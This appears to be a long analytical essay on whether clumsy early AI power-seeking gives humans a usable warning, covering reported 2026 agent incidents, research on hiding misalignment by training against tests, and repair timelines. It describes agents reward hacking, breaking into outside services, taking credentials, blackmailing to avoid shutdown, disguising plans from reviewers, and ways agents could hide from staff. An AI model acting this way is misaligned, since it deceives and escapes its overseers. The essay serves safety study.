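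Experiments suggest that NASA's reaction was fairly normal. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. Each read that the manager's decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which luck had helped to prevent a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed.

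In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people feel risk through association but estimate probability by applying rules. If so, an engineer could correctly calculate the 67 percent in the Bayesian example and still feel that the agents are fine because nothing very bad has happened.

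People do not always react this way. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the reaction depends on how the event is interpreted. People take more risks after a near miss they see as a disaster that did not happen, but are more careful after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. AISI encouraged the second interpretation when it said that the margin between failure and success had been narrow. A battery company that loses $190,000 and cancels some keys is more likely to see the event as a disaster that did not happen.

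A study of airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by Georgetown McDonough School of Business, found that they learned from near misses only when these fell into a recognised category whose danger people already understood. People see the danger in a near-collision on a runway because they know what a collision is like. Nobody has yet seen a disaster caused by an AI system seeking power, so an agent that takes a few login keys is easy to classify as a computer security problem. *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety professionals, says that such professionals are "nearly alone" in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

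Some clumsy attempts are not near misses, because they never had any chance of success. It is then reasonable to feel safe from that particular system, but not necessarily from its successors. The experiments give little reason to think that people make this distinction.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

In late August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account of the Hugging Face incident. It described three AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI, and *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes phrases from it such as "brave comrades" and an "underground brotherhood". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed much better testing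 and containment, but he objected to describing programs as if they were people.

Seth had made a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue" a few weeks earlier. Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes him as saying that the agents in Anthropic's incident were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed worries that language like "going rogue" suits the companies, since people will hold them less responsible if the agents seem to act on their own. He uses AI researcher Kate Crawford's term "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers and users can each blame somebody else. Higgins makes much the same charge, and adds that OpenAI does not appear to have restricted its agents from getting into the government databases.

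In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio argues that people in the industry read intention into whatever a model does. One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded.

Coxon's description holds up rather well, however, since nearly all the agents in METR's sample were after the scorer. Someone who assumed that the agents were trying to understand their grading would have predicted where they went and what they looked for, whether or not the agents had feelings or a point of view. "Brave comrades", by contrast, suggests loyalty and courage, which could lead to bad predictions about what the agents would do next.

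Describing an AI as if it had a mind also does less to excuse its developer than the critics suggest. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that interns lack minds before blaming OpenAI. A company that builds an agent, turns off its safeguards and fails to watch it is responsible for the result, whatever led the agent to act as it did.

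Seth's description of the Anthropic case may be fair, since the company had told its agents to hack and had left the test connected to the internet. It fits the other cases less well, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to get onto the internet or AISI's agent to invent people. Calling all these incidents "going rogue", or all of them "following instructions", obscures the differences that premise 4 depends on.

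Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accuses OpenAI of the opposite mistake, treating a deep problem as an ordinary one. OpenAI's technical report attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Mowshowitz argues that developers will always set some impossible tasks by mistake, and that they deliberately train agents to persist. Persistent agents with impossible tasks then built the message board themselves, so the messages were largely a result of the first two factors. He compares OpenAI's response to hearing that a house has burned down and improving fire protection on that street.

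Mowshowitz thinks an agent that reasons openly about how to cheat has shown a failure of alignment, even if the cheat doesn't work, and that the attempt matters more than the particular vulnerability it exploited. He gives OpenAI some credit for planning better changes than he expected, warning that future incidents might look different, and calling for more general methods.

If OpenAI is right that the incident needed a rare combination of events, similar behaviour should nearly disappear once developers repair the tasks and close the channels between agents. If Mowshowitz is right that it came from how the agents learned to pursue high scores, it should also appear where those conditions are absent. The evidence so far is mixed. The large reduction under ChatGPT's standard setup supports OpenAI's view, though Mowshowitz replies that hacking would make much less sense there. AISI's most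 serious case supports his view, because it came mostly from one agent's long effort rather than from many agents acting together, but an impossible task may have contributed to that case too.

### Repeated failures and false alarms

The most optimistic answer to the problem of dismissal comes from titotal. He accepts that the first attack may be laughably bad and that people may relax as a result. He thinks this would be a serious problem only if very few systems were misaligned. Otherwise a second, somewhat stronger attack would follow, and then a third, and he doesn't think humanity is "dumb" enough to keep dismissing them.

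The Bayesian example partly supports him, since four independent incidents should convince a person who thought one was probably a fluke. But the accident research suggests that repetition can also make a problem seem normal. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect across seven experiments with 841 participants in a simulated world. One large disaster drove people away from the affected region more strongly than a series of small ones, even though the overall risk was the same. Some participants kept returning to danger despite having all the information they needed to avoid it.

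So titotal's answer depends on each failure being noticeably worse than the last. His fictional example shows how long that could take. People first dismiss escaped AI systems as bad malware, and then laugh at chatbots that try to hack bank accounts. Later systems crash cars, and one kills several people to protect a secret biological laboratory. People do eventually recognise the problem, but governments agree to ban most AI development only after another system has released a virus that kills thousands.

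Observers can also make the reverse mistake and see power-seeking where there is only a fault. In another of titotal's examples, a delivery system with no harmful goal mixes up two laboratories and sends smallpox to one that tests food. He doubts that the public would care whether the resulting deaths came from malice or incompetence, and expects a heavy-handed response either way. That response might happen to reduce the danger from misaligned systems, but developers would learn nothing from it about how to align them.

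False alarms are a particular problem when real cases are rare. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 unusual incidents in a year, of which 20 involve misaligned power-seeking. Its reviewers recognise 18 of the 20 and mistake only 5 percent of the other 980, or 49 incidents, for power-seeking. Of the 67 alarms they raise, 49 are therefore false. By the end of the year, the engineers may well be ignoring the alarms. Each false alarm also adds to the record of failed predictions that discredits the objectors in Bostrom's story.

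### Graded warning levels

One way to limit both mistakes is to assess incidents together instead of labelling each one a bug or a catastrophe in the making. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to monitor threats. It separates indicators, the kinds of behaviour that might signal a loss of control, from indications, the documented cases of that behaviour. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The institute then grades the evidence as a whole.

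| Level | What observers have documented |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
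| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that do not work, and large-scale harm |

A scale like this guards against the drift that Vaughan found at NASA, because reviewers compare each incident with a standard written beforehand. It also gives a company a way to respond to ambiguous cases. The battery company's incident would be at Level 2, which would justify searching for similar cases without telling the board that the agents are plotting.

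However, the levels measure how widespread and harmful the behaviour is, which is not quite the same as how strongly it suggests a general disposition. If ten companies made the same configuration error, the level could rise to 3 with very little added evidence of a general disposition. An agent that found a new route every time its developers blocked the last one would be much more informative, but it would stay at Level 1 if it did so in a single test. Failed corrections do not appear on the scale until Level 5, when the damage is already large.

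The July incidents are also hard to grade. They began in controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, but they involved real targets, several indicators at once and some deliberate concealment, which resembles Level 4. A developer would have rated them much less serious if it graded them by where they started rather than by what the agents did.

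## Whether fixing the visible behaviour fixes the cause

Premise 5 is that the response to a clumsy attempt fixes whatever caused it. An engineer can recognise an incident as misaligned power-seeking and still choose a repair that only hides the problem. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that its developers penalise for lying. They can penalise only the lies they detect, so the system may learn to avoid detectable lies instead of learning to be honest. The training may even teach it more about which lies people can detect. Carlsmith calls such repairs "band-aids" because they correct the behaviour but leave the fault in the system's objectives.

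At the battery company, the head of engineering could block the route the agent used by moving the login keys out of the shared file. She could also train against the behaviour by giving the agent many tasks with stray keys in reach and penalising it whenever it uses them. Or she could change what produced the behaviour. Suppose the agent's training gave full marks for meeting a deadline and none for reporting that the deadline was impossible. She could then score an honest report of a three-week delay above a result from borrowed machines.

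Blocking a route is quick and usually worth doing, but the agent still has as much reason to look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after the repair in early July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that agents with the same motivations will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

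### Discarding systems that raise an alarm

A developer can be misled about its systems even without retraining any of them. Suppose it has 100 candidate systems, of which 60 are benign, 30 are clumsily misaligned, and 10 are carefully misaligned, meaning that they misbehave only when nobody will catch them. The developer tests them all and discards any that the test flags. The test flags 90 percent of the clumsy systems and none of the careful or benign ones.

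| | Benign | Clumsy | Careful | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% |
| After one test | 60 | 3 | 10 | 18% |
| After a second, equally good test | 60 | 0.3 | 10 | 15% |

The first test cuts the misaligned share by more than half, but 10 of the 13 misaligned systems that remain are now the careful kind. Alarms fall from 27 in the first test to about three in the second. A developer who judged safety by counting alarms would think the problem was almost gone, even though about one system in seven was still misaligned.

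These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ten careful systems. Without them, the first test would leave three misaligned systems out of 63, or about 5 percent. Discarding should therefore work well early in the warning period, when misaligned systems have only local awareness, and less well once some of them can predict what people will notice.

The 27 discarded systems are also useful to researchers. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that if developers can detect misalignment, they can study how to prevent or remove it. A developer that deleted the 27 systems would lose its best chance to find out what went wrong.

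### Adjusting a system until the alarm stops

Models are expensive to train, so a developer may prefer to adjust one that fails a test and then test it again. In a footnote to their newsfeed essay, Trazzi and Armstrong say it would be disastrous to respond to every alarm by restarting and tweaking the AI until the alarm stopped.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows the danger with a simple calculation. Suppose only 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned system. The developer has a test that 90 percent of aligned systems pass and 90 percent of misaligned systems fail. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every system that fails and tries another idea, the first system to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

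Now suppose the developer trains the system to pass the test. If a small change would let a misaligned system pass while staying misaligned, training will probably make that change. The chance that the finished system is aligned then stays at about 10 percent. Unlike the 50 percent, which follows from the assumptions, this figure is a judgement about how training would go.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 candidate systems. If the developer adjusts the 27 that raised an alarm, and those systems learn only how to pass the test, 40 of the 100 are still misaligned and the test no longer catches any of them. To do as well as discarding the 27, the adjustments would have to fix the misalignment in about 22 of them.

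Starting again won't help if none of the developer's ideas work, and one commenter on the post expects the ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. Starting again also helps little if the test for alignment is weak. If only 1 percent of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

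A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers cannot keep every sign of alignment out of training, because ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment. It suggests training on some signs and reserving others for testing, since how well developers can measure alignment later depends on which signs they left out. For example, the battery company could penalise its agent for using stray keys during training and test it with a stray purchasing card only afterwards.

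### Training models not to blackmail

Anthropic ran into this problem with a real model. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this.

Researchers first tried training directly against the misbehaviour. Their tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of scenarios very similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. On average, misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

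The team then produced new transcripts in which the model explained why it was behaving well, and these worked much better. A smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice without facing any temptation itself, also worked much better.

| What the extra training showed | Millions of tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
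| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Good advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did about equally well on these tests, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also saw this difference in its released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and that model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score therefore made it look more aligned than it was. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misalignment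 harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

They also looked for the cause, considering whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or whether the behaviour had spread from other training. They concluded that the main problem was that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats. When the model had tools and a job to do, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, probably including science fiction about AIs. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

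If that explanation is right, better stories should help. The researchers trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training fixed at least part of the cause, because it worked in a setting very different from the training material.

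It did not remove every problem of this kind. After reporting this progress, Anthropic published further case studies from simulated workplaces in which an agent, for example, altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar settings

A repair can also fail when a system returns to the kind of setting where the problem started. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The paper tests three remedies that others had proposed.

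One fix is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The team trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent were misaligned.

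Insecure code had a stronger effect. When it made up a fifth of the training examples and ordinary chat made up the rest, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22 percent when the model was instructed to format its answers like code.

A developer responding to an incident would be more likely to train the model on good behaviour afterwards, and this worked better. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The code format made misaligned answers about ten times as common, but they were still only 0.41 percent of answers. I think the repair mostly succeeded, but the standard questions made it look complete. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

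The third remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the model an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to behave badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This mostly suppressed the unwanted character that the training examples would otherwise have produced. But in some models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the character back, apparently because the words themselves had become a trigger regardless of what the sentence meant.

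Inoculation left less misalignment when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and others that inoculation substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and others also found that a model still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small and artificial, and all three remedies did reduce misbehaviour. But an ordinary training run is also likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones. OpenAI's experimental model earned rewards for some of its cheating during training. Even if later training makes it behave well in conversation, it might still cheat when given an impossible task and access to a shared package store.

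### Ten failures in small models

The strongest evidence that training can reduce misaligned behaviour beyond the tests it uses comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which worked in teams of five on one failure at a time in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. Each researcher proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five tests, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

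The scoring made superficial fixes harder. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about one further test that Chen and colleagues kept in reserve.

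For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the original model on the reserved test. The methods chosen for further study reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the longer, simulated conversations designed to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the automated researchers trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Whether a repair is general or superficial therefore seems to depend in large part on how varied the tests are.

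This is a serious reply to the claim that developers will only patch the surface. But the repaired models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and were probably too weak to work out what a test was for and wait until it was over. In the example of 100 systems, the experiment gives evidence about the 30 clumsy ones but little about the 10 careful ones.

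An early study with a much stronger model is encouraging but harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had chosen the training data using the same kind of simulated conversation as the test, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

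Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that taught OpenAI's experimental model much of its cheating. They also point out that automated researchers cannot measure their progress when a failure is new and no test for it exists. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt to fix them slow and expensive.

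Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, the agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported result. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Where people cannot easily check the research, it may contain errors that neither they nor the agents notice, and developers may become confident in a repair that doesn't work.

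### How to tell whether a repair reached the cause

A repair that fixes the cause should also work in settings that weren't part of the repair. Suppose the battery company's original agent takes unauthorised access in 40 percent of tests with stray keys and 35 percent of tests with a stray purchasing card. Training it against the use of keys lowers these figures to 1 percent and 30 percent, while changing the marking instead lowers them to 6 percent and 5 percent. The first repair looks better in tests with keys alone, but the second has done far more to change how the agent treats other people's property.

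The engineers should also test the agent in conditions close to the original incident, with a weekend deadline and a familiar-looking shared file. The fish recipes show why ordinary test questions are not enough. They should repeat the tests after any later training, because the agent may relearn the old habit if that training rewards it.

A model that has learned to recognise tests could pass them and still be misaligned. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on being able to measure what the model has detected.

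Removing the suspected cause gives more direct evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the tasks that rewarded cheating and one without them. If only the first copy breaks into other systems when it gets stuck, those tasks are very likely part of the cause. If both do, the developer has to look for another cause. This would be expensive for a large model, so developers might have to try it on smaller ones and hope the result also holds for the large one.

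### OpenAI's repairs after July 2026

OpenAI announced a long list of changes in August, and they include all three kinds of repair.

| Kind of repair | Examples from OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|
| Blocking routes | Tighter limits on internet access, separate layers of isolation, better-protected shared services |
| Training against the behaviour | Penalties during training for unsafe actions, practice at distrusting unauthorised instructions |
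| Changing what produced it | Rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |

Much of the plan is about security. OpenAI is moving risky work into virtual machines with two independent layers of network protection, so that a single flaw should no longer open a path to the internet, and is continuously using its own models to look for weaknesses. This is considerably better than closing one hole at a time, as the company did in early July, but it doesn't change the agents' reasons for looking for holes.

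Monitoring doesn't fix the model either, though it can make the next attempt easier to stop. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's standard instructions, which made its models over 100 times less likely to hack, also leave the model unchanged, so they help only when someone remembers to use them.

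OpenAI set aside the experimental model that did most of the hacking, which amounts to discarding the source of a warning. But a different unreleased model took part in the later attack on OpenAI's network, so discarding one model could not have been enough. The company needed to find out what its models had learned in training.

OpenAI's investigation found some likely causes. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The company reports that the agent exploited a flaw in the testing set-up, copied the original into its answer and was rewarded. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

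The new rewards for stopping safely address the first of these causes quite directly, because an agent that can earn credit by reporting an impossible task has less reason to attack a package store. OpenAI is also building scoring programs that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These could address the cause too, but only if they detect the cheating. Training will still reward the cleverest methods if the programs miss them.

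Mowshowitz raises the same concern in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Models penalised for exploiting weak scoring may learn to do it only when nobody will catch them, and to treat their overseers as opponents. He also worries that very heavy monitoring could indirectly pressure models to write reasoning that hides what they are doing, and developers would then lose their best source of evidence. His broader concern is that OpenAI treats reducing the symptoms of misalignment as reducing misalignment itself.

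The figures OpenAI published in August don't settle whether the new training fixes the cause, because they measure its standard instructions and its monitors, not models that have had that training. A better test would run a retrained model without those instructions, give it an impossible task unrelated to hacking, and leave it a way to cheat.

Mowshowitz prefers Anthropic's approach, which tries to shape a model's character instead of targeting each bad behaviour. The blackmail experiments give him some support, since explanations and stories worked better than examples of good conduct alone. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, and such training was a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI.

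## How long the warning period would last

Repairs help only if developers finish them before any misaligned system has global awareness. Premise 6 assumes that people can notice a clumsy attempt, understand it and fix its cause by then. The July incidents showed that narrowly aware agents exist, but not how soon such agents will learn to take people into account when they plan.

### One ability or two

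A warning period requires AI systems to see what they could gain from power before they can predict how people would respond to their attempts to get it. In a footnote to his 2021 report, Carlsmith suggests that the gap between the two might be very small, because the awareness that lets an AI see the benefits of real-world power may be "closely akin" to the awareness that lets it foresee and avoid getting caught. If so, the second could soon follow the first, even if AI capabilities in general improve gradually. The period of open attempts would then be very short, if it happened at all.

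The battery company's agent makes this easy to imagine. It worked out that a machine going down would slow the screening, and it wrote a script to prevent that. It would have needed much the same reasoning to foresee that someone might cancel its keys and to work out how to prevent it, the only difference being that a person would cause the interruption.

But feedback about people comes more slowly than feedback about machines, and in July OpenAI's agents showed one of the two abilities without the other. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who offers the footnote only as something that could happen "in principle". His claim is about how quickly the second ability follows the first, and observing one group of agents for a few weeks can't settle that.

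### When the incidents stop

Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings, whether or not they are better aligned. If so, the end of the warning period will be hard to recognise. Suppose the battery company finds eight unauthorised uses of login keys in one quarter, retrains its agents, and finds none in the next. The company could not tell from that drop alone whether the agents had become better aligned.

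If incidents still occurred independently at the same average rate, the chance of a quarter without any would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The head of engineering can safely conclude that something changed. But the retraining may have worked, or the agents may have learned which uses finance will notice. A quiet quarter is about equally likely in either case, so it shouldn't change her view of which is more likely. If she thought beforehand that a real fix was three times as likely as concealment, she should still think so, even after another quiet quarter.

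She needs evidence that would differ between the two cases. For example, she could audit every charge on every account, including the small charges that finance never queries. If the agent had stopped taking keys, the audit would find nothing.

### A jump in general capability

The warning period could end because systems suddenly become much better at everything, including predicting people. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast "take-off", in which AI quickly becomes much more capable and riskier, from a discontinuous one, which is much faster than expected from past trends. A fast take-off leaves developers less time to respond and, if it is also discontinuous, less time than they planned for.

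AI capabilities have grown quickly but fairly steadily on public measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, eleven models set new records, none by more than 3.2 points, or about 12 weeks of progress at the average rate.

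However, these records date models by their public release. Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic was already using its Fable model internally in February 2026, and Epoch AI dates the release to June. A jump in capabilities inside a company could therefore happen months before it appeared in the public trend.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a closer view of progress inside the company, where METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the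 current acceleration.

These estimates are quite uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well that evidence applies to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

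The important question is whether the acceleration compounds, with each faster generation of models speeding up work on the next. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also finds the trend alarming, but he allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than people expect. A doubling of speed is far from a jump, but it would roughly halve any warning period whose length depends on general progress.

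### A small missing piece

Agents could also learn to plan around people without any jump in their general scores. Cotra thinks the July agents' blindness to people was probably "context-specific and pretty fragile". As chatbots, the same models give users advice about their mothers and show a sophisticated understanding of human behaviour. The agents got their ideas about the scorer from the paper that introduced ExploitGym. If that paper had said that people read the transcripts to check for cheating, as METR's staff do, she thinks the agents would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to fool people.

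On the podcast, Cotra says the agents could have hidden from staff by watching the company's internal chat for signs that someone had noticed them, and by posting warnings on the message board to send less traffic. They were already dividing up work and telling each other to wait. She doesn't think hiding would obviously have been harder than what they did, so it might not have required any new capability.

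This is the best available support for Carlsmith's footnote, since the agents may have lacked only a single fact about who checks the work. It also fits the earlier finding that a few lines of safety guidelines made an agent use much more of what it already knew about risk. But nobody has given the experimental model a different paper to see what it would do, and the outside investigators couldn't because they had no access to the model. Agents that knew about human reviewers might have tried to fool them, or might have behaved better.

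Capability trends can't reveal a change like this. An agent that begins to ask who reads the logs could get the same score on a programming test as one that never does. A smooth average can also hide abilities that improve at different speeds. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a test called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on such conditions in their recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

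Developers could get a more useful trend by giving each new model the same tempting task and recording how often it takes access it has no permission to use, and how often it hides this from people. They would run one version of the task that doesn't mention human review and one that includes a document describing it. If hiding became common within one or two generations of the first attempts, the footnote would look right. If models kept making open attempts for several generations, even after reading about the reviewers, developers could expect a longer warning period. They would still have to watch for models that recognised the test.

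### Many agents acting together

A group of AI agents can become more dangerous in a few days without any of its members improving. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company about three days after they began using a new message board. The main change was that they could share tools, credentials and ideas.

In the same way, sharing could spread awareness that people might be watching. Suppose that each agent has a 1 percent chance of realising that a human might read its logs. Almost every agent working alone would then act clumsily. On a board with 50 agents, the chance that at least one realises this is about 39 percent, and with 700 agents it is 99.9 percent. If that agent posts a warning and the others follow it, the whole group becomes careful at once.

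This didn't happen in July, although more than a thousand agents used the board. Either the chance was far below 1 percent or the few agents that thought about human attention didn't persuade the rest. Large groups are also easier to notice, and the agents' combined traffic brought down OpenAI's package store. To stay hidden, a group would need nearly all its members to cooperate, since one careless agent could expose the others. Agents acting together may therefore give an early and very visible warning, but warnings may then quickly disappear if the agents learn to keep each other quiet.

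### How much time a useful warning needs

Whatever ends the warning period, a warning is useful only if

warning period > time to detect + time to agree on the meaning + time to repair.

The OpenAI case gives rough figures for the first two delays, detection and explanation. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May 2026. OpenAI says it realised on 20 July, 69 days later, that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. METR published its explanation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, 37 days after that and 106 days after the first note.

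Nobody has measured how long the warning period lasts, so the 180 days assumed here are only for illustration. A period of that length starting on 12 May would end on 8 November, leaving 74 days for repair. A period of 120 days would leave only 14, and one of 100 days would end before the explanation came out.

Developers can stop using a system before they repair it. Carlsmith notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. OpenAI had shut down the experimental model's family by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. Stopping took nine days from when OpenAI recognized the problem. But the company still has to change its training before it can safely build the next models.

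The three stages can also overlap. OpenAI began tightening its security weeks before METR explained what the agents had been trying to do. Better monitoring should shorten the first stage. AISI noticed its agents' activity after three days. With that delay, a 180-day warning period would leave 140 days for repair.

On the other hand, 37 days may be too short for people to agree on what an incident means. OpenAI and its critics still disagreed after 26 August about whether the incident was a rare accident or reflected a deep problem with training. Agreement can be slow even when a company has defined its warning signs in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's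 early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

Outsiders may also be slower to detect attacks. Around September, Willison drew attention to an undisclosed attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the public needs about four months to learn of an attack, a 180-day warning period leaves roughly two months for everything else.

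Faster progress makes the condition harder to meet. The table uses METR's range of estimates for Anthropic and assumes that 180 days is the right length at the old rate of progress, that the agents' awareness improves in step with their general capability, and that people take as long as they did in 2026.

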